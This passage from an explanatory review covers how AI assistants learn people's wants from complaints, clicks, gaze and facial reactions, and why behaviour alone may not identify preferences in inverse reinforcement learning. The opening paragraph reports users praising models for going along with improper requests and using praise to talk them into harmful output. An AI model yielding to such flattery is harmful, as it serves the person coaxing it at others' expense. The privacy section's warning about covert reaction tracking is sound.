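Praise is easier to recognise, but a developer may not want to reward what people praise. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the messages, they saw that people tended to praise the model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many people used praise to talk a model into something harmful. The researchers don't say how often this happened, and in WildChat, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests. The praise may well be accurate evidence that these people got what they wanted, but it doesn't show that the model should have given it to them.

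Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the requests that had led to a complaint, with or without access to the complaint, and trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex ones. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations.

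| Training | Vicuna, short | Mistral, short | Vicuna, complex | Mistral, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

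Showing the complaint gave the best results on short questions but much worse ones on complex questions. With LMSYS conversations, it again hurt results on complex questions and helped only Vicuna on short ones. Much of the improvement in the table comes from copying a stronger model, which is why new answers to random requests do so well.

One explanation is that the training teaches a model to add things nobody asked for. Suppose Alice asks for a soup recipe and then adds that it's for six people. The new answer serves six, but the training pairs it with her first message, which doesn't mention a number. Guessing at unstated wishes can improve the answer to a short, vague question, but it leads the model away from its instructions when a long request already spells everything out. Liu and colleagues also suggest that learning from complaints may fix failures on easy tasks without helping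 on hard ones.

They didn't test either explanation, but another result supports the first. They used a *reward model*, a program that scores answers roughly as people would, to compare the two kinds of new answer on LMSYS conversations. Answers written with access to the complaint won 48% of the comparisons when the reward model was given both the request and the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

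Follow-up messages may be more useful for scoring answers than for rewriting them. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat and trained a reward model on them. The model matched or beat conventional reward models, which are trained on comparisons that people were asked to make, and it improved as the number of users grew. Errors from misread messages probably partly cancel out over that many examples, whereas a model that imitates rewritten answers learns whatever each complaint added to them.

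### What it means when nobody copies the answer

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method that learns from wordless actions such as clicks, copies and skips. It assumes that a person copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act on it. Answers therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether the person liked the answer and whether they were inclined to act. Three of these groups look the same in the logs because the person didn't copy the answer.

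| Group | Liked the answer | Inclined to act | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Not copied |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Not copied |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Not copied |

Silence after an answer creates two statistical problems. The first is *missing negatives*, because the log doesn't record when someone dislikes an answer. A program that treats every uncopied answer as bad will learn that jokes are bad, since people rarely copy them. The second is *selection bias*. People are more inclined to act on some answers than others, so the program can't correct for silence by the same amount everywhere.

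Suppose Alice likes 60% of the assistant's recipes and 60% of its jokes. She copies 90% of the recipes she likes but only 5% of the jokes she likes. Bayes' rule then gives:

| | Chance she liked it if she copies it | Chance she liked it if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 100% | 13% |
| Joke | 100% | 59% |

Not copying a recipe is strong evidence against it, while not copying a joke means almost nothing.

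A real system doesn't have these percentages. ImplicitRM trains one small neural network to estimate how likely the person is to like an answer and another to estimate how likely they are to act on it. It uses the two estimates to calculate the probability that each uncopied answer belongs to each of the three silent groups. It then uses these probabilities as partial labels to improve both networks, and repeats the process.

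Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is right on average if the group probabilities are right. This condition is hard to meet because the log records only how often people copy, which is the product of the two estimates. Alice copies 3% of the jokes, but she could equally well like 60% and copy 5% of those, or like 5% and copy 60% of those. Choosing between these explanations requires information other than her copying.

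The researchers tested the method on three datasets. The table gives R², the share of variation in the answers' actual ratings that each method's predictions account for. In UltraFeedback, those ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
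| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Removing either correction lowered R² on the last dataset. It fell to 0.68 when the method no longer allowed for people liking an answer they hadn't copied, and to 0.65 when it no longer learned how the inclination to act varies. Training a language model with ImplicitRM's scores also made its responses safer. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, one model scored 0.93 when trained this way, compared with 0.84 with the simplest method and 0.91 with the best competitor.

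However, Wang and colleagues didn't observe real users in these experiments. They took answers that already had ratings, hid the ratings and simulated which answers users would copy, using the same rule that ImplicitRM assumes. The results show that the method can undo this distortion when it has the expected form. ImplicitRM counts every copy as approval, but in real use someone might copy a ridiculous answer to send to their sister.

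### Mouse movements and gaze

People who don't copy or reply still usually read the answer, and how they read it may show what they thought of it. Chang and colleagues recorded 59 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. The workers asked language models 1,336 multi-turn questions about topics they had chosen and wanted to learn about. In 695 cases, they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which part of the text they were looking at.

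The researchers turned these traces into measurements, such as how long a person spent on each answer and how far they read. People tend to read more of an answer they like. A *random forest*, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, then predicted from these measurements which answer the person preferred.

| Evidence | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extra training | 53% |
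| Text only, a small model trained on the task | 55% |
| Mouse, gaze and text length, all measurements | 61% |
| The 50 most useful measurements | 64% |
| The same without gaze | 63% |
| The same without the mouse | 61% |

The text-only models did little better than guessing because both answers were usually good and the workers knew little about the topics. Predicting satisfaction without any reaction was also hard in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026). Four language models were used to predict whether real users would like parts of a research assistant's personalised output, and they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

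The main result of the mouse and gaze study is a rise from 55% to 64%, using the 50 most useful measurements. The researchers picked these using all their data, including the cases on which they then tested the predictions. This can make a method look better than it is, so the 61% from all the measurements is the safer figure.

Mouse movements were more informative for long answers because people have to scroll through them. To scroll, they put the pointer over the text box, which keeps it near what they are reading. With a short answer, they can leave the mouse anywhere, so their gaze is more informative. In the recordings, the mouse followed the gaze closely for medium and long answers but only loosely for short ones.

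How useful 64% accuracy is depends on how many traces can be combined. One trace that is right 64% of the time is about as informative as a single move of the cup by Alice when β = 0.5. If every trace were an independent clue to the same preference, a majority vote would need roughly 30 of them to be right 95% of the time. At 61% accuracy it would need about 50, and at 55% about 270. A company with millions of users can collect that many in minutes and learn which of two styles most people prefer. An assistant judging whether Alice liked tonight's answer has only one trace and will be wrong more than a third of the time.

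Some errors also don't cancel out. If Alice lingers over an answer because it confuses her, the assistant will misread her behaviour every time she is confused. The traces are much better for ranking two answers than for judging how good either was. When the workers scored a single answer from 1 to 5, the predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their scores.

Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers out of 10 before and after. This is how much the average score rose with each source of preferences:

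| Source of preferences | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The workers' own stated choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions without the mouse | 0.11 |
| Predictions with mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Predictions without gaze | 0.35 |

Adding the webcam data nearly halved the gain, perhaps because the random forest had learned some of the noise in it. Guesses based on the mouse surprisingly beat the workers' stated preferences, but the comparison wasn't quite equal because the training gave more weight to confident predictions and the stated preferences came with no measure of confidence. The gains are also small on a 10-point scale, and a language model did the scoring.

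### Facial reactions

Alice doesn't use a mouse with the household robot, but it can see her face. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a program could learn a task from people's expressions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. A neural network learned to identify, from their expressions and head movements, which event had just happened.

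The network ranked the three events better than chance on recordings of the same people that were left out of its training. The six researchers also tried the task, with the events disguised. Five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically significant margin. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi adjusted its driving in response to their facial reactions. In nine cases it earned more than it would have by driving at random, and in seven it ended up favouring a reward function that led to the best behaviour. This is promising, but the participants had nothing to do except watch, and money was at stake with every move.

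Faces are harder to interpret in everyday life. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot made 43 errors, and people visibly reacted to 98% of them. But they also reacted to many other things, including each other, their phones and the robot's successes.

| Reaction | During errors | During the rest of the interaction |
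|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Stepping in to help the robot | 44% | 0% |

The first column gives a share of errors and the second a share of whole interactions, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Even so, a robot that took smiles for approval would often have counted dropping the coffee capsule as a success. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Grimaces and offers of help were much better signs of an error, but most errors produced no grimace, and more than half produced no offer of help.

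People may not show dissatisfaction on their faces during a conversation. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had 40 people talk about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant remarks or said too much or too little. After each exchange, the participants pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, and they reported mistakes in 27% of exchanges. A program that analysed their faces could not tell these exchanges from the others. The same kind of program did much better on short clips of people who were plainly confused, so the first program probably failed mainly because the participants' faces showed too little.

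Seventeen human raters then watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and were right 56% of the time. They would have scored 70% by answering "no mistake" every time, since 14 of the 20 contained no reported mistake. This is the strongest evidence here that people who don't react aren't necessarily satisfied, because the participants had noticed the mistakes and said so when asked. The button may have made them react less, since people who can report a mistake by pressing it have less reason to frown. People reacted much more to the coffee robot, perhaps because a missing cup of coffee matters more than an odd remark about a recipe.

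Programs seem to read a person's reactions better when they have been trained on that person. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) used a camera worn around the neck to read facial reactions to robot errors, and the system worked especially well for people whose reactions were already in its training data. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success when models were trained and tested on the same person, but did not test them on anyone new. An assistant that needed this kind of training would have to record Alice's face for some time before it could interpret her reactions.

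### Consent and privacy

Fully informed consent is awkward in research on natural reactions, because people may react differently once they know what the recording is for. Cui and colleagues obtained consent but told people only that the recording was for research, then debriefed them afterwards. A household assistant could hardly keep its purpose secret, and users who know that a frown changes what the robot does may frown on purpose. Secret recording would be worse, and Cui and colleagues warn that someone could film people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, work out what they believe and use that to influence them.

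Because some people were just walking past the robot, Stiber and colleagues taped a line on the floor around it and put up signs saying that anyone who crossed the line would be recorded. They kept a recording only if the person also gave written consent, and the camera that detected arrivals stored no video. They left passers-by out of the analysis. These precautions would be difficult to copy in Alice's flat, where her flatmate and visitors can't easily avoid the robot and may never have agreed to be recorded.

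Mouse tracking is less intrusive than filming but easier to hide, because a website needs permission through the browser to use the webcam but not to follow the pointer. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, stored no video and anonymised the workers, but they acknowledge that their results may encourage companies to track people without permission. The results give companies little reason to use the webcam, which raised accuracy by only one percentage point and made the trained models worse.

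## Could a complete record of behaviour settle what a person wants?

An assistant that misreads a smile, or has only one mouse trace to go on, might do better with more data. A person's wants are *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would leave only one possible answer.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers a record of any length that contains only what the person happened to do and say. Two possible Alices could leave identical records even though one would like to live with her partner and the other wouldn't, because the subject has never come up. Any procedure that uses only the record has to treat them alike. If it is right about one of them 70% of the time, it can be right about the other at most 30% of the time, so for at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. Asking Alice might help, but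 a longer record of the same kind wouldn't.

Most research on identifiability simplifies the task by assuming that the assistant knows Alice's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that haven't arisen. The assistant can then predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for longer won't resolve any remaining uncertainty about what she wants.

### Ambiguities that do no harm

Some reward functions differ only in their scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If Alice values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, multiplying both numbers by ten or adding 100 to both still leaves tea with the higher value, so an assistant with any of these reward functions would serve her tea.

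The reward function that is zero everywhere is a more serious problem, because an assistant that adopted it would have no reason to make Alice tea. As Ng and Russell noted, it makes every policy equally good, so it fits whatever she does. It fits only because "Alice acts optimally" means just that nothing else would have been better. Under the noisily rational model, Alice would choose tea on half of all mornings if she had no preference. If she chooses it on 95% of them, the model rules out the zero reward function, and with β = 1 the reward for tea must be about 2.9 higher than for coffee.

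A slightly careless person therefore reveals more than a perfect one. If Alice never made a mistake, her choices would show that she prefers tea but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds the same difficulty with people who are still discovering what they like, such as Alice with her new box of six teas. If the assistant can assume only that her choices become, on average, as good as always picking the best one, the record reveals her favourite in each situation but generally not how she ranks the other five. If she is noisily rational, the assistant can recover the rest, more accurately for situations she is often in.

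Another ambiguity concerns the point at which a reward arrives. *Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, gives each situation an arbitrary number Φ (phi), called its potential, and changes the reward for each step as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step Alice has to wait for it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Alice is on the sofa. She can stay there all evening, or she can walk to the kitchen and then either have tea or leave without it. The table gives the kitchen three different potentials and leaves every other potential at zero.

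| | Φ(kitchen) = 0 | Φ(kitchen) = 10 | Φ(kitchen) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the kitchen | −1 | 8 | −10 |
| Having tea there | 5 | −5 | 15 |
| Leaving without tea | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Staying on the sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for walking and having tea** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Total for walking and leaving** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With a potential of 0, Alice likes tea and slightly dislikes the walk. With a potential of 10, she loves arriving in the kitchen and dislikes tea, though not as much as leaving without it. The totals are the same because the formula adds an amount when she enters the kitchen and subtracts the same amount when she leaves. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour can't reveal the difference because a noisily rational policy depends only on how the options available at a given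 moment compare. Once Alice is in the kitchen, a potential of 10 lowers the value of both her options by 10.

### Exactly how much stays open

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out the full set of reward functions that fit a complete policy under each of the standard human models. They assume that the human model is correct and that the assistant knows the discount factor and how the world works.

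| Human model | What the policy leaves open | What it settles in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Which policies are best, but usually not how the rest compare |
| Noisily rational | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the outcomes of one action | How all policies compare |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for unpredictability) | The same as for noisily rational | How all policies compare |

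The result for a person who acts optimally also requires the record to show every action that ties for best. If Alice likes two teas equally but always takes the one on the left, the assistant can't tell that she likes the other just as much.

Reward can be moved between the possible outcomes of an action without changing behaviour, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose Alice's kettle blows a fuse half the time and makes tea the other half. Tea might be worth 10 to her and a blown fuse 0, or tea might be worth −100 and a blown fuse 110. Switching on the kettle is worth 5 on average either way, so she behaves identically.

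*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar theorem for situations and actions that vary continuously, such as the angles of a robot's joints. It adds that rewards for things the person never does also remain undetermined. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit the behaviour and chooses among them by favouring those with a simple structure. A common alternative is to fix one number in advance, for instance by giving one action a reward of zero in every situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes such conventions in both economics and machine learning. They make the answer unique, but it may not be Alice's own reward function.

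### When the environment changes

Whether this matters depends on what the estimate is for. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with its counterpart in economics. Its main example of success in machine learning is Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The recommendations are for much the same road network as the trips, so the reward function only needs to rank routes correctly on that network.

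Economists more often ask what would happen if something changed. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers estimated what Danes want from cars, then predicted the effects of cutting the country's very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied in the past, so past behaviour gave little direct guidance. A forecast like this depends much more on which reward function the researchers choose from those that fit the data.

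Alice's assistant faces the same problem if it buys a flask and offers her tea on the sofa. She has never been able to have tea there, so her policy doesn't determine how much she would value it. If the assistant assumes that tea is worth the same everywhere, the reward function with Φ(kitchen) = 0 gives the flask a value of 5, while the one with Φ(kitchen) = 10 gives it a value of −5, which implies that she would rather go without.

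A change in the discount factor can also make the assistant's advice depend on Φ. Suppose the assistant plans for Alice with γ = 0.6 instead of 0.9. With Φ(kitchen) = 0, walking to the kitchen for tea is worth −1 + 0.6 × 5 = 2, so it is still a good idea. With Φ(kitchen) = −10, it is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so the assistant would advise her to stay on the sofa.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three standard models, even a tiny change in how the world works removes any guarantee. Whatever the person's policy was, two of the reward functions that fit it are as far apart in the new environment as any two can be. This distance reflects how much the person could lose if an assistant pursued one when the other was true. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. If an electrician repairs Alice's wiring so that the fuse blows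 only 40% of the time, using the kettle is now worth 6 if she likes tea and −16 if she likes blown fuses.

An assistant with a sensible prior would dismiss the idea that Alice likes blown fuses because almost nobody does, but it would be relying on knowledge of people in general, since her policy before the repair gave no reason to dismiss it. Behaviour in more than one environment can help. If the assistant also sees that she uses the kettle more after the repair, it can rule out a love of blown fuses.

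All of these results assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. Behavioural evidence favours *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership. Suppose Alice's reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits afterwards, and a reward t steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + t) of its full value. At home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

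When people discount the future at a rate that isn't constant, a complete policy (what they would do in every situation) provably doesn't, in general, contain enough information to identify the best policy, even in the same environment. If Alice makes a plan at home that conflicts with what she prefers at the gym, it isn't even obvious what "best" means for her.

### Wants and planning

So far the assistant has known how Alice's wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it has to work that out as well. They call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. It contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. Their argument runs as follows:

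1. Behaviour is the joint product of a reward function and a planner.
2. If the planner could be anything, every reward function fits every policy.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't pick out the right combination.
4. The assistant therefore needs assumptions that it can't get from observation.

Suppose Alice drinks tea every morning, although there is always coffee.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
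|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and plans well | 1 | 0 | Picks the best option |
| She has no preference and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are |
| She hates tea and always picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Picks the worst option |

All three predict tea every morning. Any reward function is consistent with Alice's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does exactly what Alice does. Watching her in a hotel or at her sister's house doesn't help, because the planner can follow a fixed rule that also covers what she does there. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which evidence from several environments can reduce.

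The possible loss is large. Suppose a drink Alice likes is worth 1 to her and one she dislikes is worth −1. If she likes coffee and dislikes tea, an assistant that always serves tea loses 2 each morning compared with serving coffee. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, whichever drink she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that in general, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the record makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

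When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. Adding a few lines to the shortest program that reproduces Alice's behaviour gives the explanation "she wants nothing and follows this program", or "she wants to do exactly what this program does". The second explanation implies that Alice wanted salt in her tea the morning she put it there.

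A reasonable explanation needs a lot of detail to separate mistakes like the salt from choices she meant to make. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for products. A full account of a person's mistakes would have to include the size of this effect for each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer than the absurd ones.

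The result about reversed signs is firmer. If we put a minus sign in front of both the correct reward function and the correct planner, we get an explanation in which Alice wants the opposite of what she actually wants and is as bad at getting it as she is good at getting what she actually wants. This explanation fits the same behaviour and is hardly any longer than the correct one.

### Simplicity applied to the whole mind

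The conjecture faces a serious objection. A reasonable account of Alice is long, but so is any program that reproduces her behaviour, because that behaviour comes from a human brain. The shortest such program might describe how her mind works, including what she wants and where she goes wrong. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, since each would have to contain it. Physics seems to work this way. A single law could list every event in the history of the universe, but physicists look for shorter laws and are right to trust them.

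However, the shortest program that predicts everything Alice does might not divide her mind into wants and planning, because her brain may have no such division. If she drinks tea after dinner partly for pleasure and partly out of habit, the program would describe both, and someone would still have to decide which the assistant should serve and which it should help her overcome.

Simplicity also does little to rule out explanations with reversed signs. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. If the minus signs take three bits, the assistant would be 89% confident that Alice wants roughly what she seems to want, and 11% confident that she wants the opposite. Anyone who has met Alice is more certain than that. A simplicity prior over the whole of human psychology may therefore lead to the right mechanism, but people's confidence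 about each other must have another source.

### Speech, biology and shared judgements

Choosing between explanations that fit the same policy requires assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply, about which wants are likely or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

What people say can't settle the question on its own, because speech is behaviour too, and a planner that follows a fixed rule might say "I love tea" only because the rule includes saying it. *Normative assumptions*, an online essay, discusses the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. Under that assumption, if Alice tastes the salt and says she wishes she had picked up the sugar, the assistant can classify picking up the salt as a mistake. The essay also considers trusting what people say more generally, but notes that people sometimes lie, mislead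 or leave things out.

Biology could help by showing how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, also called Alice, who holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is relying on the odds, which favour her. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call, the first because of the cards and the second because of Bob's behaviour. Someone who could observe her brain activity might be able to tell which one she has, provided they already knew which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

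Even knowing the full mechanism behind a person's behaviour may not settle what they want. Another essay, *humans have no values*, describes a simple hypothetical machine that keeps pressing one button and switches to another whenever an outsider presses a third. Even though its entire program is known, the machine could either value the first button and lose control of itself when the outsider interferes, or have its values changed by the outsider.

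People easily judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and they tend to agree. In experiments by Baker and colleagues, for example, people largely agreed about the goals of moving dots. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers too. An assistant could try to learn those assumptions from people's judgements of each other. This would probably work for tea and salt, but it would be less reliable where the judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that they vary between cultures and between people in the same culture, and that even one person's judgements can change after hearing an argument. Trusting the judgements is itself a normative assumption, though most people would accept it in easy cases.

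### Worst cases and ordinary mornings

The theorem about losses concerns the worst reward function that fits the behaviour, however unlikely that function is. An assistant that is 99.9% sure Alice likes tea expects to lose only 0.002 each morning by serving it, even though it could lose 2. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how often assistants will go wrong, but it does show that the 99.9% has to rest partly on assumptions about people and is only as reliable as they are.

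There is some evidence that roughly correct assumptions are enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that small errors in the model of human behaviour led to only small errors in the inferred reward function, both in simulations and with demonstrations by real people. Skalse and Abate object to how this study measured error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite ways.

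### Learning a person's biases from data

An assistant could try to learn a person's planner instead of assuming one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a version that chose noisily.

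To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Each of their two methods added a further assumption. In the first, the program was given the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. It learned the person's planner from those tasks and used it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the second, the program was given none of the rewards. It started with a planner trained to be nearly optimal, then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit the behaviour.

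The table shows how much reward each approach earned when planning with the reward function it had inferred, as a share of the maximum possible. The figures are averages over all 12 kinds of simulated person.

| Approach | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person plans perfectly | 67% |
| Assume that the person is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
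| Learn the planner, starting from a nearly optimal one | 85–86% |
| Learn the planner without either kind of help | −4% to 3% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the program had help. Without help, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, much as one would expect from the theorem. Yet one version without help predicted the simulated people's actions on new grids better than any other approach, so a program can be the best at predicting what someone will do while inferring almost nothing about what they want. For people who planned perfectly, that version was right 72% of the time, compared with 62–64% for the methods that had help.

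Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic about learning biases than these averages might suggest. Their neural network could only approximate planning, so they also tried replacing it with an exact calculation that assumed people planned well. When people did plan perfectly, the exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward, compared with 86–87% for the learned planners. They concluded that the approximation lost more reward than learning the biases gained. Their full results support this only for people who chose without noise. When choices were noisy, the exact calculation earned as little as 9%, while learning from known rewards earned at least 79%. All the people were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show which approach would suit real people.

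*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes learning how people behave from tasks with known rewards. For instance, an assistant could ask Alice to play games with a clear score. This works only if she plans the same way at home as she does in a game. Shah and colleagues consider that kind of assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Alice may think five moves ahead at chess but reach for a cigarette without thinking ahead at all.

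## What errors follow from a wrong model of how people behave?

An assistant that can't learn from data how Alice makes decisions has to rely on assumptions, which will be partly wrong. Researchers call the mismatch between the assumed model and people's real behaviour *misspecification*. Skalse and Abate point out that eliminating it completely would require answering many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

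More evidence doesn't correct this kind of error. It can make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer, whereas merely ambiguous evidence would leave it unsure. Suppose Alice would rather have lunch at a vegetarian café but gives in to doughnuts two days out of three. The assistant assumes that she is noisily rational with β = 1, and considers only two possibilities, that she values doughnuts 1 unit more or 1 unit less than the café. Its confidence that she prefers doughnuts rises or falls with each lunch, as it did with her steps towards the kettle. Starting at 50%, it reaches 73% after three lunches, 95% after nine and 99.995% after thirty. Lowering β to 0.5 slows this down, but the assistant still reaches 99.3% after thirty lunches.

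### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model of human behaviour that allows for temptation and false beliefs. In the paper's example, someone is walking around a small town looking for lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes in. The shop has another branch closer to where she started.

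She should have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted doughnuts, or kept walking if she wanted the café. The usual model can explain her path only as a random error. Evans and colleagues explain it with hyperbolic discounting, which in the previous section led Alice to join a gym and then not exercise. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −9 one step later, when she feels sick. The café is worth 6, and delays shrink rewards by the same formula as in the gym example.

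| Where she is | Value of doughnuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 5 steps from the doughnuts and 7 from the café | 10/6 − 9/7 ≈ 0.4 | 6/8 ≈ 0.8 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop, 2 steps from the café | 10 − 9/2 = 5.5 | 6/3 = 2 |

She sets out for the café but ends up eating a doughnut, even though, without discounting, the café is worth 6 to her and the doughnut only 1. Another person who knows she is easily tempted might take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. Her detour would suggest both that doughnuts tempt her and that she would rather not eat them.

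Like the model of the hungry student and the food trucks, the researchers' program compares combinations of preferences and beliefs. It also varies the strength of discounting, the amount of random noise and whether the person foresees her own temptation. In one test, the record covered three lunches: the person ate doughnuts twice and took the long way round to the café once. The program calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. With temptation left out of the model, the result was that she preferred doughnuts and the café lunch was noise.

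Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion could easily be evenly split. The result still suggests that people don't simply count how often someone chooses each option, but it can't show that the café is the right answer, because the researchers invented the walks.

People's explanations depended on what else they knew. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the restaurants and had seen her choose the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of her path. People without this background more often suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer branch, or that she had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed.

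Inferring biases and preferences together therefore tends to make an assistant less certain, since more explanations fit the same few actions. The answer also still depends on assumptions, such as how likely random noise is. When Evans and colleagues made noise less likely in the prior, the probability that the walker preferred the café rose above 59%. The method can find only biases that someone has thought to include. An assistant whose human model leaves out temptation could predict every cigarette Alice smokes and still not realise that she wants to quit.

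### Options the person never considered

Alice buys a small, expensive bag of peanuts in shiny packaging without noticing that the supermarket also sells a larger, cheaper bag. If the assistant assumes that she compared the two, it will infer that she likes shiny packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

This example is from Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). If β = 1 and the bags differ in value by 1, three such purchases would make the assistant 95% confident that Alice prefers the small bag. But if she noticed only the small bag each time, she would have bought it whatever she preferred, so the assistant should have stayed at 50%.

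Freedman and colleagues tested different mistakes about the choice set in simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could think of, and a robot inferred a reward function from it while assuming the person had chosen from a different set of routes. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with one that knew the real choice set. A negative number means the mistake helped.

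| Options the robot assumes | Best option was open to the person | Best option was not open to the person |
|---|---|---|
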